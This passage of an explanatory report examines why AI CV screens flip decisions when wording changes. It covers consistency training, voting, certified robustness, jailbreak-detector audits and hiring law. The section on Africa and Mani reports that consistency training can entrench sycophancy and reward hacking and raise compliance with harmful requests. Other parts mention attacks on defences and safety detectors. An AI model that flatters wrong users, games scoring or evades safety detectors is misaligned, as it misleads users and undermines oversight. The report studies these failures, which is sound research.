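|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hejabi and colleagues | Yes, unseen templates | No | Yes, other datasets | No |
| Choi | Yes, but from the same two paraphrasers | No | No | No |
| *Hallucination-R1* | Yes, including from three other models | No | Another set of factual questions | No |

*Hallucination-R1* comes closest to a deliberate search for failures, because its paraphraser had learned to cause mistakes, though in Qwen2.5-3B rather than the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. A harder test would train the paraphraser again against the fine-tuned model and count how many new failures it finds. Until someone does this, the results are evidence only that fine-tuning patches some failures, including on some new wordings and tasks.

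### The wording of the training prompt

Developers also have to choose how to word the instruction in the training examples. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this choice can affect a model's other abilities even when it hardly affects performance on the task being trained.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned a model on one task, then on a second task with either the original instruction or one of 20 paraphrases. They tested the resulting 21 versions on both tasks and on a third, new task. All 21 did about equally well on the second task but differed widely on the other two. For Llama-2-7B on one set of tasks, the gap between the best and worst paraphrases was 156% of the original instruction's score on the first task and 110% on the new task.

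Instructions that produce such gaps can look almost interchangeable. Compared with the original instruction, training with "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review" lowered the score on the first task by 65%, while training with "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review" raised it by 91%. These are relative changes, which can look large if the original score was low.

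Chance may explain some of the variation, because a bad training run could damage several abilities at once. But the researchers could partly predict the results before training. Training tended to damage performance on other tasks less when it used instructions under which the model already gave the target answers a higher probability. Choosing the best of about 20 instructions by this measure improved average performance across a sequence of tasks in every comparison, usually by less than three points.

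Consistency training is a form of fine-tuning, so the results from Shi and colleagues are relevant to it, although the study did not measure flips. A developer who trains a CV screen to give consistent decisions should try several wordings of the training instruction and check that the model can still do its other tasks, such as citing the relevant lines of a CV.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Consistency training can make a model give the same wrong answer to every wording. Suppose a classifier is right about an item in two of five wordings and wrong in the other three. Four of the ten pairs of wordings get matching answers, so agreement is 40%. If the majority answer becomes the training label and the model learns to give it for all five wordings, agreement rises to 100% and accuracy on the item falls from 40% to zero.

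Some of Hejabi and colleagues' results suggest this. On the hardest version of a task about whether one sentence follows from another, training Qwen2.5-3B on the majority label raised its agreement from 52.8% to 72.4%, but its F1 score rose only from 31.0 to 34.1, about what guessing among three answers would give. On a task about word meanings, the full method raised Llama-3.2-3B's agreement from 59.5% to 65.1% but lowered its F1 score from 35.4 to 29.8.

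The problem can get worse if the model keeps producing new labels during training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which training rewards answers that match a wrong majority, so the model gives the wrong answer more often and the next vote is even more one-sided. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model trained this way on problems from a maths competition, and most of the majority answers were wrong from the start. By the end of training, nearly all of the model's answers to each problem matched, and its accuracy had fallen to zero.

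Those experiments took votes over repeated answers to the same question, not over paraphrases, but the same loop could occur with either. One way to interrupt the loop is to take all the labels from a fixed, earlier version of the model. This made training more stable in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). It keeps errors from building on each other but doesn't correct the original labels. Majority votes can be useful for training even when many of them are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies why, and describes the question of when this works as unsettled.

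Before training a model on majority decisions, an employer can reduce the risk by checking those decisions on a sample of CVs with known correct outcomes. Hejabi and colleagues found that majority labels were least reliable on the datasets where their method failed to improve accuracy.

### Ignoring a change that matters

A model can also learn to ignore too much. Researchers first studied this problem, called excessive invariance, in image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks can overlook changes that matter as well as react to changes that don't. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that training against one of these errors can make the other worse.

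Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to pictures of handwritten digits so that people would see a different digit. For example, changing 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a 5. When people agreed the digit had changed, an ordinary network gave the new digit as its answer 51% of the time in one set of tests. Networks built to resist small changes gave the new digit only 8% to 27% of the time.

For 87% of the test images, one of the tested networks gave the correct answer and was mathematically guaranteed to keep it under any change within a stated limit. One researcher edited 50 images by hand, staying within the limit but trying to change the digit they showed. The network's answers matched people's on only 12% of the edited images. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered changes that should have altered the answer.

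The same thing can happen with text. "Has managed staff" and "has not managed staff" differ by one word, and a check based on shared words might accept them as paraphrases. If a job requires management experience, an applicant described by the first phrase should pass and one described by the second should fail. Training that treats the phrases as equivalent will penalise a screening model for judging both applicants correctly.

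The table compares two screens, one that separates the two applicants and one that passes both. It uses the same calculation as before, and the task term has the correct labels.

| Probability of passing without and with "not" | Task performance | Agreement | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.905 | −1.01 | −4.63 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | −3.05 | −0.095 | −3.14 | −3.52 |

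With λ = 1, the correct screen still scores higher than the one that ignores "not", because the labels outweigh the penalty. The screen that ignores "not" scores higher at λ = 5, and without labels it would do so at any positive λ.

A better paraphrase check would help, but a perfect one may not be achievable. Tramèr and colleagues proved that it is as hard to build a distance measure that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes as it is to build a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure for CVs could screen every new CV correctly by checking whether it was closer to one known pass or to one known rejection.

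Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two answers are consistent is usually much easier than producing the right behaviour from scratch. A developer only needs to collect enough pairs of CVs that are clearly equivalent, without judging every possible pair. But the trained model will also treat the CVs in other pairs alike, and some of those may differ in a way that matters.

Training can include pairs that should receive different answers as well as pairs that should match. In the framework of Pres and colleagues, the agreement score can require opposite answers to contradictory inputs. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) applies a similar idea to text classifiers. It calls a model "fickle" if it reacts to changes that don't matter and "obstinate" if it ignores changes that do, and it trains against both errors. For a CV screen, changes that matter could include replacing "managed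 staff" with "has not managed staff", "helped to manage staff" or "applied to manage staff".

### Strengthening an unwanted tendency

If a model is biased however the text is worded, making its answers more consistent won't remove the bias and may strengthen it. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this by training 108 models to each have one of four flaws, then applying seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs.

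The first flaw was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, in this case about a simple maths problem. The second was reward hacking, or exploiting faults in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. The third was emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour in other areas. The fourth was reliance on misleading words in restaurant reviews.

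| Flaw | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Misleading words | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

These figures cover all seven methods. Five train a model on its own selected or revised answers. The other two use pairs of prompts, one with a biasing cue and one without, and train the model to answer both as it answers the one without the cue. These two reduced reward hacking by about 50 percentage points on average but increased sycophancy by 10 and 19 points.

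This happens because the training target is the model's own answer to the prompt without the cue. If that answer is flawed, training copies the flaw to the prompt with the cue. Africa and Mani point out that earlier studies had better results with sycophancy because they started with models that usually gave sound answers to the neutral prompts.

Much of the increase occurred in base models, which lack assistant training. Among Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but hardly changed in the assistant versions. The flaws were also artificial, so the results may not apply to ordinary commercial models.

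The result for misleading words is the most relevant to text classifiers. A model might learn, for example, to associate the word "ambiance" with good reviews. Most of the methods worked by comparing different answers to the same review, so the word was always present and the training didn't discourage the model from relying on it. Consistency training can remove a word's influence only if the word appears in some of the inputs it compares and not in others.

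The same limit applies to CV screens. A screen that scores AI-polished CVs higher may do so however its instruction is worded. Training it on reworded instructions would make its decisions more consistent but would not remove this bias. To reduce the bias, the employer would have to train the screen on pairs of polished and unpolished CVs that state the same facts, with a reliable label for each pair.

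### How far could this training go?

Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will generalize the way instruction tuning does, where a model trained on a limited set of instructions learns to follow many others. A model trained on enough kinds of consistency might likewise become consistent in ways it wasn't trained to be. The improvements on other datasets in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, and with other paraphrasers in *Hallucination-R1*, give this idea some support. A more direct test would use a kind of rewording that was absent from training, which neither study did.

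Africa and Mani counter that consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, and that this training can reinforce whatever a model already does consistently. They also found an unexpected side effect: scores on a test of whether models comply with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. A developer who measured only flips would have missed this rise. Other kinds of fine-tuning might have a similar effect, so consistency may not be the cause.

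The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Pres and colleagues do not want models to be perfectly consistent, and recommend combining agreement with a separate measure of good performance. Africa and Mani recommend correcting known biases before consistency training and testing for them again afterwards. An employer with reliable labels can follow both recommendations. If a screening model is trained only on its own majority decisions, there is nothing to stop the training from making its existing mistakes more consistent.

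## Can voting or mathematical proof guarantee a stable decision?

Voting over several wordings can make a classifier's decisions much steadier, but it doesn't help when all the wordings share the same flaw. A mathematical proof can guarantee that a decision won't change, but only for a specified set of rewordings, usually the replacement of single words with synonyms. For GPT-3.5, a large model by the standards of this research, the published guarantees cover fewer than four replaced words per text on average. Developers can also avoid part of the problem by giving the language model less to decide.

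### Voting over paraphrases

An employer can reword each CV several times, have the screen judge every version, and take the majority decision. Suppose each version of one applicant's CV passes with probability p, independently of the others. If p = 0.8, as with the legal officer CV on Talenteria, two versions get different decisions 32% of the time.

In a vote of 11, the applicant passes if at least six versions pass. With p = 0.8, the chance of this is about 98.83%, so two independent votes disagree about 2.3% of the time (2 × 0.9883 × 0.0117).

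| Chance that one version passes | Two single readings disagree | Two votes of 3 disagree | Two votes of 11 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32% | 19% | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 46% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting helps least with borderline applicants. At p = 0.5, it doesn't help at all, however many versions vote.

Voting also makes the screen's more frequent decision even more likely, including when that decision is wrong. If a qualified applicant passes in only 40% of wordings, a majority vote over 11 wordings passes them about 25% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting over repeated answers hurt small models in this way on most hard science problems.

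The 2.3% disagreement rate assumes that the versions are independent, which paraphrases of one CV rarely are. Suppose a fifth of the ways an applicant might write their CV include a phrase that makes the screen reject it, and every paraphrase keeps this phrase. The screen then rejects all 11 versions of such a CV and passes all 11 versions of any other. A randomly chosen version still has a 0.8 chance of passing, but two votes of 11, each on paraphrases of a separately written CV, disagree 32% of the time, as often as two single readings.

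Usually, paraphrases share only some of their errors. If the results of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, then n votes steady the pass rate only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes would. With ρ = 0.3, 11 votes are worth 2.75 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than about 3.3. Using several models to write the paraphrases may lower the correlation, because they are less likely to keep the same words.

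### What voting achieved in tests

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) tested voting over reworded instructions. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B sorted 500 questions by the type of answer expected, such as a number, a person or a place. Liu wrote 20 instructions with the same meaning, half formal and half conversational, and turned off random sampling. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the instruction.

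GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different instructions for 71% of the questions on average. When each label was instead chosen by a vote across five instructions, two such votes agreed on nearly 90% of the questions. With ten instructions per vote, agreement reached 95% and average accuracy rose by about 9%, but the cost and running time were ten times those of a single instruction.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. All the groups came from the same 20 instructions, so two random groups of ten would have five in common on average. One person wrote all the instructions, and different writers would probably vary more. The wording of the questions never changed.

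Voting can make answers steadier without making them more accurate. *Same Question, Different Answers* compared six models' results on the original TruthfulQA questions with their majority results over paraphrases. With voting, the share of correct results fell for five models and rose for one, with changes from −2.6 to +0.9 percentage points.

Running a model several times on the same wording is simpler than writing paraphrases, and *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference* (2025) proposes combining such runs to stabilise text classification. This reduces random variation, but if the model rejects a particular wording on every run, the combined result will also be a rejection.

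### Checking every listed synonym at once

Voting tests only some wordings, so an untested one may still flip the decision. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the decision stays the same for every wording in a stated set. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) produced such certificates with interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition. Each word in a film review could change to any of up to eight similar words. The median review had 10^31 permitted versions, far too many to test individually.

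The method works with ranges instead of individual versions. A very simple screen might add up a number for each word and pass a CV if the total is at least 1.0.

| Word | Value | Permitted replacements | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| managed | 0.8 | led (0.6), supervised (0.7) | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| six | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |
| people | 0.5 | employees (0.6), staff (0.7) | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The lower ends of the ranges add up to 1.2 and the upper ends to 1.6, so all nine permitted versions pass. The proof does not require scoring any of them separately.

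A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the method finds the smallest and largest value among the permitted words. It then calculates a range for each number the network computes, using the ranges of the numbers that go into it. To multiply two numbers, for example, it multiplies the ends of their ranges in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. If the final range lies entirely on one side of the threshold, no permitted combination of words can change the decision.

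The ranges are often wider than they need to be, because each step ignores connections between its inputs. If v lies between 0 and 1, then v − v is always 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives −1 to 1. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, by minimising

(1 − w) × ordinary loss + w × upper limit on the worst-case loss,

where w sets how much the worst case counts.

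Their best network was provably right under every permitted combination for 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. A search for harmful synonyms lowered its accuracy only to 75.0%, so the proof missed very few of the reviews on which the network was stable. Under the same search, an ordinarily trained network stayed right on only 8% of the reviews according to the preprint, or 12% according to the abstract that Jia and colleagues later published. On unaltered reviews, however, their best network was less accurate than the ordinarily trained one (81% compared with 89%).

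The method works poorly on deep networks because the excess width grows from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method gave no usable result for BERT.

Long texts can cause the same problem. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, describe a simple network whose internal numbers stay within a fixed limit, but whose calculated ranges grow by about 20% with each token and are at least 20 times too wide after 20 tokens. They also proved that carrying the ranges from one token to the next adds no excess width in some designs, including Mamba, which reads text of any length with a fixed-size memory. The calculations for each token can still add some, and the models they tested were small.

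### Turning a vote into a proof

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids these ranges by basing the proof on a vote. The method replaces every word with one chosen at random from a list of up to 100 related words, classifies the result, and repeats this many times. The class chosen most often becomes the decision. This technique is called randomised smoothing.

If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the software draws its random replacements from the synonym's list instead of the original word's. Because the two lists overlap, many of the random versions could have come from either text, so the vote can't change much.

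For each word i, let qᵢ be the smallest share of its list that it has in common with the list of any permitted synonym. If the attacker can replace R words, Ye and colleagues proved that no class's share of the vote can change by more than

d = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R,

using the R words with the smallest overlaps. In the worst case, the leading class loses d and the runner-up gains d. The decision is safe if the gap between them is greater than 2d.

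Suppose an attacker can replace two words in a CV, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90. Then d is 0.145, and the gap must exceed 0.29 for the method to certify the decision. If the CV passes in 80% of the random versions, the gap is 0.60, so no permitted synonym can flip the decision. If it passes in 60%, the gap is 0.20 and the method can't certify the decision, although it may still be stable. If the attacker can replace ten words, each with an overlap of 0.95, more than 90% of the random versions must agree.

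With BERT, the method certified correct decisions for 87.35% of film reviews, even when the attacker could replace every word. An ordinary BERT classifier was right on 91% of unaltered reviews but only 20.1% after a synonym attack. On Amazon reviews, a smaller network reached a certified accuracy of only 24.92%, still above the 14.00% from the method of Jia and colleagues.

Longer replacement lists overlap more but also include less suitable words. For the smaller network on film reviews, certified accuracy was 65.6% with lists of 20 words, 81.2% with 100, and 65.1% with 1,000. With the 1,000-word lists, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.5%.

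The proof applies to the vote over all possible random versions. The software tests only a sample of them, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Developers can reduce this chance by testing more versions.

### Certificates for larger models

Methods that analyse a network's internal calculations still focus on small models. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) limits how quickly a network's output can change and how quickly that rate can itself vary. It reports a certified accuracy of 90.7% on one set of texts, but covers only LSTMs and CNNs, two older types of network.

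Voting methods need only the model's answers, so they can be used with larger models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied one to GPT-3.5. A language model first reduces each text to its most informative words. The software then removes some of these at random, fills the gaps with synonyms, and has GPT-3.5 classify the result. It does this 1,000 times per text and takes a vote, leaving out versions whose meaning appears to differ from the rest.

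The proof relies on the chance that the software removes the word an attacker changed. If it keeps two of 20 words at random, it removes any particular word 90% of the time. Changing one word can then affect at most 10% of the versions, so with two classes, that change can't reverse a decision that more than 60% of the versions support.

Wang and colleagues report that the certificates covered an average of 1.58 replaced words in a sentence from a film review, 3.51 in a news article and 1.16 in a school maths problem. An employer with 500 applicants would need 500,000 classifications to certify every decision this way.

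There are also two reasons to treat these figures as estimates and not strict guarantees:

- The proof assumes that two texts give identical versions once the software has removed the word on which they differ. But the software fills the gap with a synonym of the missing word, and the original word and its replacement may have different synonyms.
- The certificate counts changes to the shortened text. Changing one word in the full text could lead the language model to keep a different set of words, which might alter several words in the shortened version.

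In a separate test with the open model Vicuna, two automated attacks still succeeded against this defence 27% to 41% of the time.

### What a certificate leaves out

These certificates cover only one-for-one word replacements, not reordered sentences or inserted words. None of them would cover changing "managed six people" to "led a team of six", even if "managed" and "led" were listed as synonyms, because the change turns three words into five. Bouri and colleagues add that many methods assume the developer knows which synonyms an attacker will use, which is often unrealistic.

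Lists of synonyms also don't reliably show which words mean the same thing. Jia and colleagues considered grouping words connected by a chain of similar words, so that a model could treat each group as a single word. But the words at the ends of a chain can have opposite meanings, even if each link is reasonable. One group would have contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

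*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) therefore uses two lists for each text, one of harmless edits and one of edits that change the meaning, such as adding "not". It applies them to software that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares their similarity, as some CV screens do. The aim is a large value of

gap = (smallest change from a meaning-changing edit)² − (largest change from a harmless edit)².

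Software that gives every text the same numbers would have a gap of zero. The check is exact for the edits on the lists but does not cover any others, and someone still has to decide which edits belong on which list.

### Testing a detector with harmless paraphrases

A statistical test can limit how often a classifier makes one kind of mistake without proving anything about individual decisions. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) applied this idea to safety detectors, which are classifiers that flag requests that try to make a language model break its rules. A false alarm is a harmless request that the detector flags.

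The test ranks the original's score against the scores of its paraphrases. Suppose someone writes 19 paraphrases of a harmless request and the detector scores all 20 versions. If nothing sets the original apart, each version is equally likely to score highest. If the detector flags the original only when its score is higher than all 19 others, it will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This limit holds for any detector and does not require a large sample.

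The assumption that nothing sets the original apart is called exchangeability. Formally, swapping the original with any of its paraphrases must not change the probability of any possible set of scores. Machine-written paraphrases could easily violate this. If they are more polished than people's requests, and the detector gives higher scores to informal language, the original will rank first more than 5% of the time.

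The exchangeability assumption is difficult to check. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper about detecting changes in data, proves that no test can establish exchangeability from a single sample, so passing such a test is not evidence that the assumption holds. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) explains that the assumption fails when developers set a threshold using some groups of items and then apply it to different groups. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) warns that it also fails in practice because requests from real users are related to one another, for example when several come from the same conversation.

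Punjabi audited five detectors (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) using paraphrases of 150 harmless requests from two existing test sets. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. The original requests' ranks were also far from evenly spread, so the detectors did not treat the wordings alike.

Punjabi then calculated a separate threshold for each request. False alarms fell to between 11% and 23%, but the detectors also caught fewer harmful requests. On a standard set of harmful requests, the five detectors had caught between 36% and 100%. With the new thresholds, Llama Guard 4 caught 42% and the other four caught only 10% to 14%, about the rate at which the adjusted detectors flagged harmless requests.

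One possible reason is that comparing a request with its own paraphrases removes what they have in common. If every version of a request is harmful and scores equally high, the original doesn't stand out. An employer who used such a test on a CV screen could limit false alarms but would have to measure missed cases separately. The guarantee covers only the average rate of false alarms, so an individual applicant's result could still change with a new wording.

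### Extracting facts and scoring them by rule

Another approach is to have the language model extract facts from a CV instead of making the decision. The model fills in fixed fields, such as the number of people managed, years of experience and licences held. Ordinary software then applies a rule, such as passing applicants who have managed at least five people and have at least two years of experience.

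If e(x) stands for the fields extracted from CV x and r for the rule, the decision is r(e(x)). Two wordings that produce the same fields must therefore get the same decision. "Managed six people" and "led a team of six" both pass if the model enters 6 for each. Polished prose can affect the decision only if it changes a field.

The remaining instability is in the extraction. The model might enter 6 for "managed six people" but leave the field empty for "led a team of six" because it is unclear whether leading counts as managing. Clear field definitions, such as "people led or managed", help. But if each of ten fields has an independent 2% chance of differing between two wordings, at least one will differ for about 18% of CVs (1 − 0.98^10). Not every difference changes the decision, since a rule requiring at least five people gives the same result for six and seven.

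*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) shows that a fixed marking scheme doesn't remove the effect of wording. A language model used one to grade students' answers. Paraphrasing the answers made little difference, but replacing words with synonyms reduced the reliability of the grades more than any other change tested, including typing errors. Some of the lower grades were justified because some synonyms changed the meaning or made the grammar inconsistent.

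Voting can make the extraction more consistent. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a medical billing system that predicts several elements of each case repeatedly and takes a majority vote on each. This reduces random variation, but a CV screen would also need to combine votes across different wordings to reduce the effect of wording.

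The rule itself can be stable but wrong. The keyword scores in Chen and Xiao's study hardly ever flipped, but they ranked candidates poorly. A rule also can't count relevant experience that its fields don't cover. Fixed fields therefore work better for requirements that an employer can state precisely, such as a licence, than for qualities such as judgement.

### Sending disagreements to a person

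An employer can also use disagreement between paraphrases as a warning. The screen classifies several versions of a CV, decides automatically if the classifications all match, and otherwise sends the CV to a person. The table shows the results for three independent versions.

| Chance that one version passes | CVs sent to a person | Two submissions get opposite automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|
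| 0.95 | 14% | 0.02% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3.1% |

Unlike voting, this helps with borderline applicants. If a CV has a 0.5 chance of passing each reading, two single readings disagree half of the time, but two groups of three give opposite automatic decisions only 3.1% of the time. The reviewer often makes the final decision for such CVs, so the benefit depends on how well that person judges.

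*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared the two uses of disagreement on AI agents that answered questions, with repeated runs instead of paraphrases. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 0 to 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but those models then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. If runs of a CV screen disagreed about as often, a person would have to read roughly four CVs in ten.

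Using more reworded versions gives a finer measure of uncertainty. *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications* (2025) had a language model write 15 rephrasings of each of 179 questions, took the most common class as the answer, and used the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. If eight votes go to one class, four to another and three to a third, the first class wins, but the answer is much less certain than if all 15 votes matched. An employer could send staff the CVs with the most divided votes first, up to the number they have time to read.

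Referral misses errors that all the paraphrases share. If a screen wrongly rejects every version of a CV, there is no disagreement to trigger a review. To find such cases, the employer would also have to send a random sample of the unanimous decisions to a person.

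## What protects applicants when a screen is unstable?

Few of the rules that protect job applicants would reveal that a decision depended on wording. Most American rules deal with discrimination, so they focus on differences between groups of applicants, not on whether one person would get the same result with a reworded CV. The European Union's AI Act will require recruitment software to be robust, but only from December 2027. Human reviewers could catch some decisions that depend on wording, although they tend to follow the software's advice when candidates are closely matched.

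### The European Union's robustness requirement

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, including the use of software such as a CV screen to filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

Article 15 requires developers to make a high-risk system appropriately accurate and robust, and to keep it that way for as long as it is in use. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. They must also protect it against inputs designed to cause mistakes. These duties could cover both ordinary rewording and a deliberate search for wordings that fool the screen.

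But Article 15 sets no maximum flip rate and doesn't require developers to test reworded inputs. A stated accuracy figure is also a poor guide to the flip rate. A pass-or-fail screen that judges 90% of applicants correctly under each of two wordings can still flip on up to 20% of them, because its mistakes may affect different people each time. Developers of recruitment software normally assess their own compliance, so the protection depends largely on what they consider "appropriate" and on the technical standards that accompany the Act.

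These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Applicants therefore can't yet rely on Article 15.

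### Audits that compare groups

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass, and divides it by the rate of the group that passes most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate.

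The groups are based on sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool scores applicants instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, but under the four-fifths rule in US federal guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Equal selection rates can hide many flips. Suppose two groups of 500 people apply, and someone then rewords every CV without changing its meaning.

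| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass with the original wording | 200 | 200 |
| Passed before, fail after rewording | 10 | 80 |
| Failed before, pass after rewording | 10 | 80 |
| Pass after rewording | 200 | 200 |
| Flip rate | 4% | 32% |

Rewording changed 180 of the 1,000 decisions, and people in group B were eight times as likely to have theirs change. The tool still looks perfectly fair by its impact ratio, which is 1.00 with either wording. A real auditor would be even less likely to notice the changes, because the audit uses only the CVs that people submitted.

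An audit can detect an effect of wording if the groups write differently. Suppose a screen favours polished prose and one group submits fewer polished CVs, so that 30% of its members pass compared with 40% of the other group, a ratio of 0.75. The auditor would see the gap but would need another test to show that writing style caused it.

Averages can hide differences between jobs as well as between people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications that went through pymetrics, whose software assesses applicants by how they play online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in about one in ten positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was too large to put down to chance. Stanford HAI's summary of the study,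 *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. An auditor who averaged the two would miss the difference.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, and note that New York City's guidance lets auditors combine data from several employers. They also cite research showing that employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the city's law applies to them. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, the city can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised its enforcement.

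To detect flips, an auditor would have to run reworded copies of the same CVs through the screen and report each group's flip rate next to its selection rate.

### Rules in California, Colorado and Connecticut

Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated screening. Employers must keep the data from these systems for at least four years. When an applicant alleges discrimination, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results. The regulations don't require a rewording test, but the stored data could help an expert run one later if the same version of the model were still available.

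Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the original law would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and that the replacement drops this duty. The new law, SB 26-189, focuses on transparency, notice, records and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It covers job applicants and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It could be delayed because the attorney general must first complete the detailed rules, as Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes, and because the AI company xAI has a legal challenge pending, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports.

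Human review is more useful against flips than a group audit because it examines each person's application. A reviewer who reads a rejected CV may see that "led a team of six" meets the requirement for management experience. But the reviewer won't necessarily learn that wording caused the rejection, so the screen may go on making the same mistake. If only rejected applicants get a review, nobody will recheck the people who passed only because of how their CVs were worded.

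Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending against discrimination claims by blaming AI. But as in California, the applicant still has to show discrimination. A person who lost a job because the screen preferred "managed" to "led" would have no claim on that ground alone.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* could establish

*Mobley v. Workday* is a major test of whether a company that sells screening software can be liable for discrimination in other companies' hiring. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer for the jobs Mobley applied for, so the case depends partly on whether it acted as the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court allowed this argument to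 proceed because employers had plausibly handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. This was an early ruling, and the court has not decided whether Workday discriminated.

Several of the claims rely on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that private disparate-impact lawsuits have become more important since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the principle in civil rights enforcement.

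In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she let claims under California law proceed. The applicants had sufficiently linked these claims to California by alleging that Workday designs and operates its tools there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also allowed a disability claim but dismissed a claim of disparate impact based on race, according to HR Dive.

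On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group of applicants suing together over age discrimination and to refuse permission for wider class actions. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that employers' own recruiters made the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It adds that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If the judge breaks up the group, its 15,000 applicants would have to sue individually.

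If the applicants eventually win on the agency argument, vendors could be directly liable for discriminatory screening. That would give vendors a strong reason to test their software, but it would not make instability alone unlawful. An applicant would still have to connect the instability to a protected group, for example by showing that a screen lowers scores for phrases that older applicants tend to use.

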